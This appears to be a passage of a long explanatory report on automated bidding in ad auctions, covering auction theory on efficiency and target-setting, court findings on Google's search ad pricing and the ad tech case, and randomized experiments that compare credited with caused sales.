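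Search pages usually sell their positions through a version of the second-price rule called the generalized second-price auction. Deng, Mahdian and colleagues (2023) show in *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* that the one-half guarantee can disappear entirely in this auction. Their worst case needs a second position that gets almost no clicks compared with the first, which they consider unlikely in practice. Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* that the one-half guarantee holds again if the software scales all of an advertiser's bids by one multiplier, even for shopping ads where one retailer can win several positions.

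Randomizing the winner helps a little. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (Mehta, 2022) describes a two-bidder auction in which the higher bidder wins outright only if its bid is at least 1.7 times the other. Otherwise the lower bidder wins 40% of the time. This makes it more expensive to win traffic that is worth more to someone else, and it raises the guarantee from 50% to about 53%. A version in which winners pay their own bids reaches about 56%. But Mehta proved that as the number of bidders grows, no truthful auction that treats them all alike can guarantee noticeably more than half.

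Better information helps much more. If the seller can estimate every advertiser's value to within 10%, using those estimates to set reserve prices and adjust the ranking guarantees at least 95% of the value. In the example, a $90 reserve on the hotel's own name would leave the hotel too little room to take the florist's searches, and total value would rise from $101 to $199. But the hotel would pay $90 for traffic it used to get free, and the seller could set each advertiser's price according to how much it can pay.

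These results mostly concern equilibria, and real bidding software may not reach one. The 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues describes cases where three advertisers' bids cycle forever, and others where two advertisers reach different outcomes depending on where they started. The guarantee of half the optimum still holds for some common learning methods that never settle. Steering the software toward a better equilibrium is also difficult. In *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-hard even to tell whether a second-price market has an equilibrium slightly better than half the optimum, which means that no fast method works in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They call a factor of 2 "hardly reassuring" when advertisers spend over $1 trillion a year. That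 is reasonable, but the factor describes the worst possible market and does not imply that real auctions waste half their value.

### A seller that can change its prices

Average targets have one advantage over maximum bids that doesn't depend on convenience. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) studies a seller without commitment, meaning one that announces a reserve price, sees what advertisers enter, and can then change the reserve before the auction runs.

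In the same market, the same shop enters a maximum of $30 per conversion, expecting to pay $10 for some conversions and $20 for others. The seller sees the $30 and raises the reserve to $30. The shop now pays $4,500 for 150 conversions worth $4,500. A shop that expects this will enter less than $30, just as it would bid below its value in a first-price auction. Its best choice is $10, which gets it 100 conversions and a profit of $2,000.

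If the shop enters a target of $13.33 instead, the seller has no reason to raise the reserve. It collects $13.33 per conversion whatever the reserve is, so it earns more only by selling more conversions. A higher reserve would raise the price of the cheap conversions, and the shop could then buy fewer of the others within its target. The shop gets 150 conversions and a profit of $2,500, and the seller earns $2,000 instead of $1,000.

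Mehta and Perlroth proved that a profit-seeking advertiser facing such a seller prefers the target, even with competitors, as long as the seller can set a separate reserve price for each advertiser and impression. In their basic model, the best target is lower than the value of a conversion and is set so that the last conversion bought costs exactly what it is worth. The seller usually gains from offering targets too, though they give an example in which it loses revenue.

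This protection works only if the target restrains spending. Suppose the shop had set a target of $20 and the market had offered only the 150 cheaper conversions. They would cost $13.33 on average, so the seller could raise the reserve to $20 and collect $3,000 instead of $2,000, and the shop would still meet its target. The protection also depends on an honest count of conversions, and it is weaker if many of them would have happened without the ad.

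The model covers a single auction round, while real advertisers return every day. Mehta and Perlroth, both at Google, note that audits, experiments and clear reports can let advertisers check whether a seller keeps its word. They also point out that the advertiser's belief is what matters, so a seller that never changes its reserve prices can still lose revenue if advertisers suspect that it does. Court records offer some evidence on how Google has changed its prices.

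### Whether to state the real target

The shop in these examples wants profit, so it has good reason to enter a target below what a conversion is worth. Even an advertiser that wants as many conversions as possible at an average cost of $20 should not always enter $20.

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, modeled the choice of what to tell a bidding algorithm as a two-stage game. Advertisers first enter a budget or a cost target, and their software then bids until it reaches an equilibrium. An auction is incentive compatible if advertisers can't gain by misstating these limits. The paper shows that neither first-price nor second-price auctions are incentive compatible for either kind of limit.

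In their budget example, two advertisers bid on four searches in second-price auctions. The first has a budget of $20 and its rival has $49.

| Search | Worth to the first advertiser | Worth to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.10 | $1 |
| 2 | $40 | $20 |
| 3 | $30 | $25 |
| 4 | $20 | $100 |

The first advertiser can win more searches for less money by understating its budget. If it enters its real budget, one possible equilibrium gives it searches 1 and 2, worth $42.10, for about $19. If it enters $10 instead, the only equilibrium gives it searches 1, 2 and 3, worth $72.10, for $10.

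The outcomes differ because the rival faces different prices. In the first equilibrium, the first advertiser bids 70% of its values, so the rival can buy searches 3 and 4 for $35. In the second, the first advertiser bids its full values, so the rival pays $20 for search 4 and would need another $30 for search 3, which would put it $1 over budget. This better outcome is also possible, but not certain, when the first advertiser enters $20.

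An advertiser's gain from misstating its goal is hard to define when an auction has several possible equilibria. Alimohammadi and colleagues used a very strict test, requiring the worst result of honesty to be at least as good as the best result of a misstatement. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, instead compared the worst results of honesty and misstatement with each other, and did the same for the best results. On either comparison, an advertiser in a second-price auction never gains by entering a cost target lower than its real one. Their proof covers any number of advertisers if the software can bid freely on each impression, but only two if it must scale all bids by one multiplier, as the standard formula does.

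Liaw and Zhu's reassuring result about cost targets doesn't extend to budgets. In the example with four searches, entering $10 improves even the worst outcome. But an advertiser rarely knows its rival's values and budget, which it would need to find such an opportunity. Alimohammadi and colleagues also found that the temptation is weaker when advertisers compete closely for every search.

Budgets do, however, benefit the market as a whole. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows that when advertisers choose their budgets strategically, any equilibrium without randomized choices achieves at least half of the highest possible total value. If advertisers can enter only a return target or a value per click, with no budget, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

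A similar difference appears when one company advertises on several platforms. According to the 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, a company that chooses the right budget for each platform can do as well as if it bid on every impression itself, but one that chooses only a target for each platform can do far worse. The best split equalizes the cost of the last conversion on each platform, not the average cost. If two platforms both average $20 per conversion but the last conversion costs $25 on one and $40 on the other, the company should move money from the second to the first.

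### What the models assume

The models assume correct predictions. If the true chance of a conversion is a fifth lower than predicted, the shop gets 160 conversions instead of the expected 200 and pays $25 for each instead of $20. Software that monitors results can detect this and lower all its bids. Errors that cancel out, such as estimates that are too high for phones and too low for computers, are harder to detect. The average prediction may be right and the shop may meet its target while money keeps going to the wrong impressions.

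More detailed predictions don't always improve the outcome, even when they are correct on average. Badanidiyuru studied whether finer predictions raise total value or the platform's revenue across different auctions and types of bidders, and found a guaranteed increase in only three settings. Finer predictions can lower prices, because each advertiser's software targets its own best prospects more precisely and fewer bidders compete for each person. They can also lead advertisers to use up their budgets on the most promising people and leave the rest unserved.

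Most of the theory also assumes that the software serves the advertiser's interests. The company that sells the ads often runs the software, and it earns more when the advertiser spends more. In the shop's case, a target of $20 brings the seller $4,000, while the target that is best for the shop brings $2,000. This conflict arises even if the software follows the shop's instruction exactly. Mehta and Perlroth allow the seller to act in its own interest, but even they assume that the bidding software buys as many conversions as the target permits.

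Evidence from real markets is thin. The 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues cites work by Golrezaei and colleagues, who found that some buyers in an online ad market behave as if they had a minimum return on investment. This supports the model's description of advertisers but doesn't test its predictions about lost value.

The main numerical comparison of auction types is *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions*, in which Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023) ran about 4.5 trillion simulations with artificial advertisers and searches. First-price auctions did best on both total value and the platform's profit, followed by generalized second-price auctions and, last, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, a truthful design for selling several positions at once. The researchers warn that real markets may do much better than the worst case, and that real software may not bid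 optimally. Measuring the loss in a working auction would require knowing what each impression was worth to every advertiser, including those that lost.

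## What court records show about Google's control of the auction

Advertisers can't see how Google turns bids into prices, but a federal judge has examined it in detail. In 2020 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google for monopolizing internet search. Judge Amit Mehta (not the Google researcher Mehta whose auction theory appears above) heard the case in 2023 and ruled in August 2024. His 286-page *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024) includes more than 60 findings on how Google prices search ads, which searches it matches them to and how much it tells advertisers.

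Judge Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with the results. It did so through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024). Google's ad pricing was evidence of its power rather than an offense in itself. A company that can keep raising prices without losing many customers probably has little competition, so the government's lawyers had good reason to ask how Google raised its prices.

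The court records are unusually good evidence of how an ad platform works internally, because Google's managers testified under oath and had to explain what they had written to colleagues. The records are incomplete, though, because lawyers on each side chose documents that helped their case, many figures are blacked out in the public versions, and Google's chat system deleted many employees' messages after a day. The findings concern text ads in the United States, mostly from before Performance Max existed, and don't cover Meta or Amazon.

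### Three pricing knobs

Google's auction has adjustable settings known as "pricing knobs" or "tunings". Jerry Dischler, then a vice president in charge of Google Ads, agreed at trial that they can affect the price of search ads, according to *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement*, the Department of Justice's slides from the closing arguments. The District Court described three of them: squashing, format pricing and a randomized second-price auction.

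Squashing raises the runner-up's score by moving the ads' predicted click rates closer together. Suppose an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its predicted click rate, the chance that someone who sees it will click. A florist bids $5 a click and has a click rate of 10%, so its score is 50 cents. A supermarket bids $6 with a rate of 5% and scores 30 cents. The florist wins and pays the lowest price per click that matches the supermarket's score. If Google then treats the supermarket's 5% as 6%, the supermarket's score rises to 36 cents.

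| | Before squashing | After squashing |
|---|---|---|
| Florist's score | $5 × 10% = 50 cents | $5 × 10% = 50 cents |
| Supermarket's score | $6 × 5% = 30 cents | $6 × 6% = 36 cents |
| Winner | Florist | Florist |
| Florist's price per click | 30 cents ÷ 10% = $3.00 | 36 cents ÷ 10% = $3.60 |

The florist pays 20% more, although neither company has changed its bid or its ad. If Google treated the supermarket's rate as 9%, the supermarket would score 54 cents and win, even though people are half as likely to click on its ad as on the florist's. The government's closing slides include the phrase "rank ads sub-optimally in exchange for more revenue", which would fairly describe that result.

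Format pricing applies to ads with extras, such as a phone number or links to several pages of the advertiser's site. These ads take up more space and attract more clicks. If extra links raised the florist's click rate from 10% to 12%, the simple formula would cut its price from $3.00 to $2.50 a click, because the florist would need a lower bid to match the supermarket's 30 cents. The florist would then get more clicks at a lower price, and format pricing lets Google charge for the extras and keep some of that gain.

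In the randomized auction, Google sometimes swaps two ads whose scores are close. If a swap is possible whenever the runner-up has more than half the winner's score, the florist sometimes loses the top position, because the supermarket's 30 cents is more than half of the florist's 50 cents. To be sure of keeping the position, the florist needs a score of 60 cents, which means bidding $6 instead of $5. A higher bid doesn't directly raise the florist's own price in a second-price auction, but if every advertiser bids more for safety, the runner-up's bid rises too and the winner pays more. This would fit the extra charge for certainty that Google mentions on its help page about prices.

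Google's general defense is that prices should rise when ads become more valuable. Adam Juda, a vice president of product management, testified that he would describe the changes less as raising prices than as finding "better prices or more fair prices", which were higher than the old ones. Google employees wrote in internal slides that one aim of tuning prices was "good value sharing between advertisers/google" and that raising prices was less risky when value was also rising. Google has also responded publicly that its changes remove irrelevant ads and that advertisers never pay more than their maximum bid, as MediaPost's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices To Meet Targets* reported.

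This defense works best for format pricing, because the extra links do bring extra clicks. It is weaker for squashing. Adjusting predicted click rates could help an advertiser with no track record, but the florist in the example gets nothing for its additional 60 cents. The promise about maximum bids is accurate, since the florist still pays less than its $5. But it offers less protection to an advertiser that uses automated bidding, because Google's software then chooses the maximum for each auction.

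### How Google tested price increases

In an experiment called Gamma Yellow, Google raised prices for 15% of advertisers for six weeks. The District Court found that about half of the revenue gain lasted after advertisers had reacted. Michael Whinston, an MIT economist who testified for the government, explained that this meant a 10% price increase raised Google's revenue by 5%. Advertisers must therefore have bought about 4.5% fewer clicks (1.05 / 1.10 ≈ 0.955). Losing those clicks costs Google very little, so the increase was profitable.

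When prices rise, a company whose budget runs out every day spends the same amount and gets fewer clicks, without making any decision. Google earns nothing extra from it, so the additional revenue has to come from advertisers whose budgets don't run out.

Advertisers might have cut back more over a year than they did in six weeks, so Google ran a longer experiment to check. An employee wrote in 2019 that the results matched the six-week responses and called this "a key reassuring piece of evidence".

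According to their internal slides, Google employees tested new prices by dividing searches into "micro markets" so that advertisers competed mostly within one group. They randomly chose which groups would get the new prices, waited several weeks and used a model to predict the effect of a full launch at different sizes. A price change for one advertiser also affects its rivals, so comparing individually chosen advertisers would have been less accurate. Google could thus measure how the whole market responded to its prices, while an advertiser sees only its own results and can't turn off a pricing change to compare.

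Employees also considered how large a price increase advertisers would tolerate. Notes for a 2017 meeting, which the Department of Justice showed in its closing slides, include the line "10% is believed to be safe". One reason was that advertisers responsible for half of all spending already saw prices change by more than 10% from one week to the next. According to the notes, Google had also launched increases of 15% and "heard nothing", and Gamma Yellow had raised prices on phones by 20% on average. Another comment put the ideal price at "1 penny less than the breaking point". A meeting note isn't company policy, but Dischler agreed in his testimony that some launches had raised prices by 5% for the typical advertiser, and that Google would still gain revenue from an increase of 15%.

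Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices, Court Orders More Transparency* reported a similar range from Judge Mehta's later opinion on remedies, with increases of 5% to 15% at a time, which advertisers couldn't distinguish from normal fluctuations. Google had also studied how advertisers explain changes in what they pay, and found that they attributed 85% of the changes to their own actions, their competitors or the season. These explanations were reasonable because all three affect prices, and an advertiser's report doesn't separate their effects from those of a change in the auction.

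An advertiser that states only a goal has even less information for detecting a price increase. A pizzeria that spends $3,000 a month on ads might get 375 orders at $8 each. If ad prices rise by 10% and nothing else changes, it gets 341 orders at $8.80. If the owner has set a firm target of $8 an order, the software instead bids less and buys fewer orders, which keeps the average at $8. Auction theory predicts this protection, but the owner sees only a fall in orders, which a new pizzeria nearby or a warm month could also cause.

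Google's financial targets influenced the timing of some changes. In 2019 the company declared a "code yellow" over weak search revenue, and Dischler wrote that his team was "shaking the cushions on launches" to avoid missing investors' expectations. He testified that his goal was "to get creative so that we could try to make our quarter". This shows that the people adjusting the auction had a goal besides the ones advertisers had entered. It doesn't prove that any particular change was bad for advertisers, since a launch can both improve ads and raise revenue.

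Judge Mehta concluded that Google had charged more for text ads than a competitive market would allow. AdExchanger's *Noteworthy Nuggets From The 286-Page Search Antitrust Ruling Against Google* quotes him as writing that the only apparent limits on its pricing were "potential advertiser outcry and bad publicity". Google's experiments support this. A seller with almost no costs gains from raising prices for as long as revenue keeps rising. By Dischler's account, Google's revenue still rose with a 15% price increase, so something other than lost sales must have kept its increases small.

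It is less clear how much the knobs cost advertisers overall. In its closing slides, the government claimed that the average price of a click more than doubled between 2013 and 2021, but the underlying figures are blacked out. Mark Israel, Google's economic expert, agreed that prices had risen on average but said the amount depended heavily on the index used. Clicks may also have become more valuable as Google got better at finding likely buyers, so the whole increase can't be blamed on changes to the auction.

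### Fewer search terms and looser matching

Google also reduced what advertisers could see and choose. A search query report lists the searches that led people to an advertiser's ads. A pizzeria that learns from the report that it is paying for clicks from people looking for frozen pizza can add "frozen" as a negative keyword, which stops its ad from appearing on searches containing that word. In 2020 Google began leaving out searches that too few people had made. For JPMorgan, the share of searches hidden rose from 5% to 20%. If hidden searches cost as much as the others, a similar change would mean that an advertiser spending $1 million spent $200,000 on searches it couldn't see, up from $50,000.

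Google's stated reason was privacy, which has some merit because a rare search can identify the person who typed it. But the advertiser still pays for the click, and automated matches are most likely to be wrong on rare searches.

Keyword matching determines which searches an ad can appear for. With exact match, an advertiser originally reached only people who typed its keyword as written. Phrase match allowed extra words before or after the keyword, and broad match let Google choose related searches. In 2012 Google extended exact and phrase match to "close variants", such as misspellings and plurals, but let advertisers opt out. It removed the opt-out in 2014. According to the District Court, the advertisers that had used it accounted for about 25% of revenue. Google later widened exact match again to include searches with the same meaning in different words.

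Google argued, correctly, that no advertiser can list every way people phrase and misspell their searches. Looser matching probably brought many small businesses customers they would have missed, but it also brings more advertisers into each auction. In the earlier example, the florist would have paid only the minimum price if the supermarket had never bid on the florist's search. Once Google decides that the supermarket's keyword is close enough to that search, the supermarket becomes the runner-up and the florist pays $3.

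Advertisers can still exclude unwanted searches with negative keywords, but only if they know about them, and the reports now omit more searches. Judge Mehta treated the two changes as a decline in quality, writing that the text ads product had "degraded in two ways". The Department of Justice later quoted this passage in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, its slides for questioning Israel.

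The scores are just as hard to check. Slides for the government's expert on advertising, published by the Department of Justice (2023), call the auction a "black box". Google doesn't tell advertisers how it calculates Ad Rank or what score any of their ads received. It rates an ad's expected click rate, relevance and landing page only as below average, average or above average. If squashing raised the florist's price from $3.00 to $3.60, the florist couldn't tell from these ratings.

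### Auction-time bidding and the SA360 claim

Some of the evidence favors Google. Large advertisers use Google's Search Ads 360 (SA360) to manage campaigns on several search engines at once. The District Court found that auction-time bidding, which Google added to SA360, raised advertisers' returns by 15% to 30% and that many of them adopted it. An advertiser that used to earn $4 in sales for each dollar of ads would therefore earn $4.60 to $5.20.

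A gain of this size would outweigh most of the price increases in the trial record. An advertiser could pay 10% more per click because of the knobs and still gain overall. However, such returns are normally measured by attribution rather than incrementality, so the true gain may be smaller. Advertisers could also have had better bidding and lower prices if Google had faced more competition.

Colorado and other states brought a separate claim about SA360. Google offered auction-time bidding for its own search ads in SA360 but was slow to support it for ads on Microsoft's Bing. The states argued that this unlawfully harmed a rival. Judge Mehta ruled for Google on this claim, largely because antitrust law rarely requires a company to help its competitors.

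The ruling settles the legal question, but the facts still matter for how much control advertisers have over their spending. If Google's software bids better on one search engine than on the other, ads on that engine will perform better, and advertisers will tend to give it more of their budget. An advertiser that follows its data could therefore be responding to a decision Google made about its own tool.

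### What the court ordered for advertisers

The government asked the court to make Google give advertisers detailed data on each search, restore a true exact match option and disclose changes to its auction. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) granted only the last request. His September opinion required Google to disclose material auction changes publicly so that it couldn't raise prices by "secretly fine-tuning its ad auctions". He refused the other two because the government hadn't shown that they would promote competition in search text ads.

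That reason is important because the judge had already found that advertisers had become less well informed and that exact match had become less exact. Antitrust remedies are meant to restore competition, but better data might only help advertisers run better campaigns on Google. In the District Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that accompanied the final judgment, he wrote that a lack of evidence had also led him to reject a plan to share Google's ads data with competitors.

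The judge narrowed the disclosure order when he wrote it into the final judgment. The District Court's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on December 5, requires Google to periodically report certain types of auction changes to the government and to a Technical Committee of outside experts. For each change, Google must either point to a public disclosure or explain why none is necessary. The government can challenge a disclosure it considers inadequate, and Google may omit trade secrets from what it publishes.

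The order requires Google to report changes that result from experiments, but not the experiments themselves. The Gamma Yellow experiment would therefore have stayed private while 15% of advertisers paid higher prices for six weeks. The order covers only the auction for search text ads, and it doesn't let advertisers reverse a change they dislike. It would mainly help them explain their results. If the pizzeria's orders fell the week Google announced a new pricing rule, the owner could consider the rule as a possible cause.

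Even these reports have been slow to start. They can't begin until the government proposes which changes Google must disclose and how often. According to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the first three committee members began full work on March 30, 2026. By May 4 the government hadn't submitted its proposal, and the two sides were still negotiating the agreement that would let the committee see Google's source code and algorithms. A later Department of Justice filing (2026) shows that they were still discussing legal protection for the committee's staff in August. Google has since objected that some of the measures the government wants go beyond the judge's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The order seems unlikely to have produced any disclosures by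 early December.

An appeal could still change the outcome. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google from sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the whole verdict overturned and argues that it won its position through "competition on the merits" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). If the court overturns the monopoly finding, Google would probably no longer have to disclose auction changes or comply with the rest of the judgment, but the testimony and documents would remain public.

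### The separate case about the open web

A second federal case concerns the software that sells ad space on independent websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied its products in these markets, DFP and AdX, to each other. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* (Montoya, 2026) describes several auction policies that strengthened Google's position, including "First Look", "Last Look" and "Unified Pricing Rules".

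An auction rule called Last Look favored Google's exchange without changing anyone's bid. The exchange could see the best price from rival exchanges before it settled its own. If a rival offered $4 for an impression and a buyer on Google's exchange valued it at $5, Google's exchange could win with $4.01. Rivals had to make their offers without knowing the price to beat. Google gave up this advantage when it moved to first-price auctions in 2019. That same year, its Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google's exchange than for others.

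These policies mainly harmed publishers and rival exchanges, and Judge Brinkema rejected the government's claim about a third market, for tools that buy ads for advertisers. The case therefore provides less evidence than the search case about how well advertisers control their spending. It shows that the company running an auction can influence which exchange wins an impression, regardless of the advertiser's goal.

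The government wanted Google to sell both AdX and its publisher ad server. On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema declined to order either sale and adopted most of the behavioral remedies the two sides had proposed. These remedies change the rules of the open-web auction but leave Google as its owner, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026). Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports that they are meant to limit Google's ability to favor itself and the ads that pass through its own servers.

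Montoya argues that the decision changes very little for Google's monopolies. The Department of Justice welcomed it but left open an appeal of the court's refusal to break up the business (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). A sale would have removed Google's incentive to favor its own exchange, whereas rules of conduct leave that incentive in place and depend on someone noticing violations. Google's auctions are hard to inspect from outside, so the powers of the court's monitor matter a great deal.

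Those powers and access to data were still in dispute in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange to rivals*, reported that the government wanted the exchange open to rivals within six months, while Google wanted twelve. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months.

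## Experiments on whether ads cause the sales credited to them

Bidding software learns from attribution records, which don't show whether an ad caused the sales credited to it. To find out, researchers have analyzed more than a thousand randomized experiments. Ads usually bring in extra customers, but often far fewer than non-experimental methods estimate.

### Credited sales and caused sales

Suppose a shop spends $100,000 on ads, and the platform credits the ads with $400,000 of sales. The shop keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods. By the platform's figures, it has made $160,000 and is $60,000 ahead after paying for the ads.

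The shop also ran the campaign as an experiment. Before it began, software randomly divided two million people into two equal groups. One group was eligible to see the ads and spent an average of $2.00 per person at the shop. The other, the holdout group, could not see the ads and spent an average of $1.90. Because the groups were chosen at random, the best estimate is that the ads caused the difference of 10 cents per person, or $100,000 in total.

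| | Attribution report | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sales from the ads | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit on those sales at a 40% margin | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the ads | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Result | $60,000 gain | $60,000 loss |

The report contains no false entries, but it credits the ads with $300,000 of purchases by people who saw or clicked an ad and would have bought anyway. If the shop had set a target ROAS of 4, the software would have met it exactly, and the shop would have lost $60,000.

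Attribution can also miss sales. Someone may see an ad on a phone, never click it, and buy the product in a store a week later. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, point out that click-based measures leave out such purchases and so can make ads look less effective than they are.

The shop needs $250,000 of caused sales to break even. Raising its target to $10 of credited sales per dollar would be enough only if its ads still caused a quarter of the sales credited to them. That share could fall well below a quarter, because the software would meet the higher target by giving up customers who are expensive to win and keeping those who were about to buy anyway.

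### Why software finds people who would buy anyway

An ad does little to influence a shopper who has already decided to buy, but attribution records make ads shown to such shoppers look very effective. In a hypothetical case, one person has left shoes in a shop's online basket and another has never heard of the shop. The software bids $20 per expected conversion, and the attribution rule credits the ad with any purchase that follows it.

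| | Shoes already in the basket | Never heard of the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the ad | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of buying with the ad | 21% | 3% |
| Bid for a credited conversion | $4.20 | $0.60 |
| Bid for a caused conversion | $0.20 | $0.40 |

The software bids seven times as much for the first person, although the ad would have twice as much effect on the second. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the software predicts purchases correctly but its training data don't record what people would have done without the ad.

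*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) describes three reasons why people who see an ad on Facebook differ from those who don't. First, as a campaign runs, the delivery system learns which kinds of people take the action the advertiser asked for, and it gives the ad more weight in auctions for people like them. Second, people who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online. Third, rivals outbid the advertiser for some people but not for others.

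In one of the 15 campaigns studied, only 6.6% of the eligible people saw the ads, and they bought about 40 times as often as the eligible people who didn't. The experiment found that the ads had raised their purchases by 2.4%, an increase that could have been due to chance. By that estimate, about 98% of their purchases would have happened without the ads, yet an attribution report would have shown an extremely successful campaign. The experiment can't separate how much of the difference between the two groups came from the delivery system's choices and how much came from people's browsing habits.

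### eBay's search ads

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes the best-known experiment on this problem, run by researchers at eBay. In 2012 the company stopped buying ads on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines for searches that included its own name. Clicks on the free links just below replaced about 99.5% of the ad clicks it gave up. People who typed "eBay" were already looking for the site, so the company had been paying for visits it would nearly all have received anyway.

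That left the harder case of searches such as "used guitar", where the customer might go elsewhere. The researchers chose regions at random, covering about 30% of eBay's American traffic, and stopped all such ads on Google there for 60 days. Sales in those regions hardly changed. The researchers estimated that eBay lost 63 cents on each dollar it spent on the ads, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3 cents to one of $1.24. (A loss of more than a dollar would mean that the ads reduced sales, which is unlikely, but the data couldn't rule it out.)

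A conventional analysis of eBay's advertising, which compared sales with ad spending across times and places, implied a return of more than 1,400%. It overstated the return because eBay spent more when and where people were already shopping.

eBay's search ads brought in new customers and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. But eBay spent most of the money on frequent buyers, who hardly responded. An unknown shop has few frequent buyers, so eBay's loss is a poor guide to what such a shop would gain or lose from search ads.

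Procter & Gamble cut its digital ad spending in 2017 and said the cut had little effect on its sales. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because there was no randomly chosen comparison group.

### Why huge experiments give vague answers

Experiments are informative, but not every advertiser relies on them, partly because people's spending varies far more than an ad could plausibly change it. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 experiments that large American retailers and financial firms ran with Yahoo, at a total cost of $2.8 million.

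In a typical retail campaign, the average person spent $7 with the advertiser, and the standard deviation was $75 because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. The ads cost 14 cents a person. At a 50% margin, they had to raise average spending by 35 cents for the retailer to earn a 25% return, so the experiment had to detect a 35-cent difference despite the $75 standard deviation.

Lewis and Rao calculated how well experiments of different sizes would detect a campaign's effect on sales. The usual measure is the effect divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. With a million people in each group, the ratio is 3.3, which is enough to show that the ads had an effect. With 100,000 in each group, it is about 1, and the experiment would miss the effect 74% of the time, even though the campaign was a good investment.

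It is easier to show that ads had some effect than to measure their return. Only 3 of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the typical retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people. The published version, Lewis and Rao's *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports a median confidence interval more than 100 percentage points wide. For example, an advertiser might learn only that its return was between a 40% loss and a 60% gain.

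The shop with two million people can draw a firmer conclusion because its ads did so badly. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of spending is commonly about ten times the average, which would be about $20 for the shop. The 10-cent difference then has a margin of error of about 5.5 cents, so the ads caused between $45,000 and $155,000 of sales. The shop lost money even at the top of that range. If the ads had been close to breaking even, the same experiment couldn't have shown whether to continue them. Separating a 10% return from a zero return would take more than 11 million people in each group.

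The same arithmetic makes comparisons without an experiment unreliable, because a tiny difference between the people who see ads and those who don't can be much larger than the ads' effect. The 2013 draft gives an example in which the difference is 600 times the effect. An ad that costs half a cent and earns $30 per sale has to persuade one person in 6,000 to break even, and the people it targets have a "10% higher" chance of buying even without the ad. The figure of 600 requires a difference of ten percentage points, which is larger than the modest gap the draft describes. If targeting raised the chance from 1% to 1.1%, the difference would be only 6 times the effect, but that would still ruin the estimate.

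Lewis and Rao argue that feedback this weak puts little pressure on companies to advertise the right amount, and they show that similar companies in the same industry spend very different amounts. Weak feedback is also a problem for automated bidding. A large campaign may produce thousands of credited conversions a day, each tied to a person, a page and a time, while an experiment on millions of people produces one imprecise estimate after several weeks. Bidding software therefore learns fastest from credited conversions, which don't distinguish sales the ads caused from sales that would have happened anyway.

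### Ghost ads

Part of the noise comes from people who were never going to see the ad. If only 3% of the eligible group sees it, the other 97% add random variation but no information about its effect. Comparing only those who saw the ad with those in the control group who would have seen it would reduce this noise, but a platform doesn't normally record ads that it didn't show.

Researchers used to show the control group an ad for a charity to identify the people who would in principle have seen the advertiser's ad instead. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer explain in *Ghost Ads* (2016) that this no longer works when software chooses the audience, because the software looks for people who respond to the particular ad. In their example, it shows ads for expensive shoes and ads for a sea-turtle rescue group to different kinds of people, so comparing the two audiences' purchases reveals little about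 the effect of the shoe ad.

Their solution is to let the shoe ad compete in the auctions for both groups. When it wins an auction for someone in the control group, the platform records a "ghost ad" and shows whichever ad would have run if the shoe company weren't advertising. The groups stay comparable because the delivery software makes the same choices in both.

Suppose an experiment has a million people in each group, the standard deviation of spending is $20, and 3% of the treatment group see an ad that makes each of them spend an extra dollar. Averaged over the whole group, the effect is 3 cents, about the same as its standard error, so the experiment would probably miss it. With the same campaign and budget, comparing only the 30,000 who saw the ad with the 30,000 in the control group who would have seen it gives an effect of a dollar, about six times its standard error.

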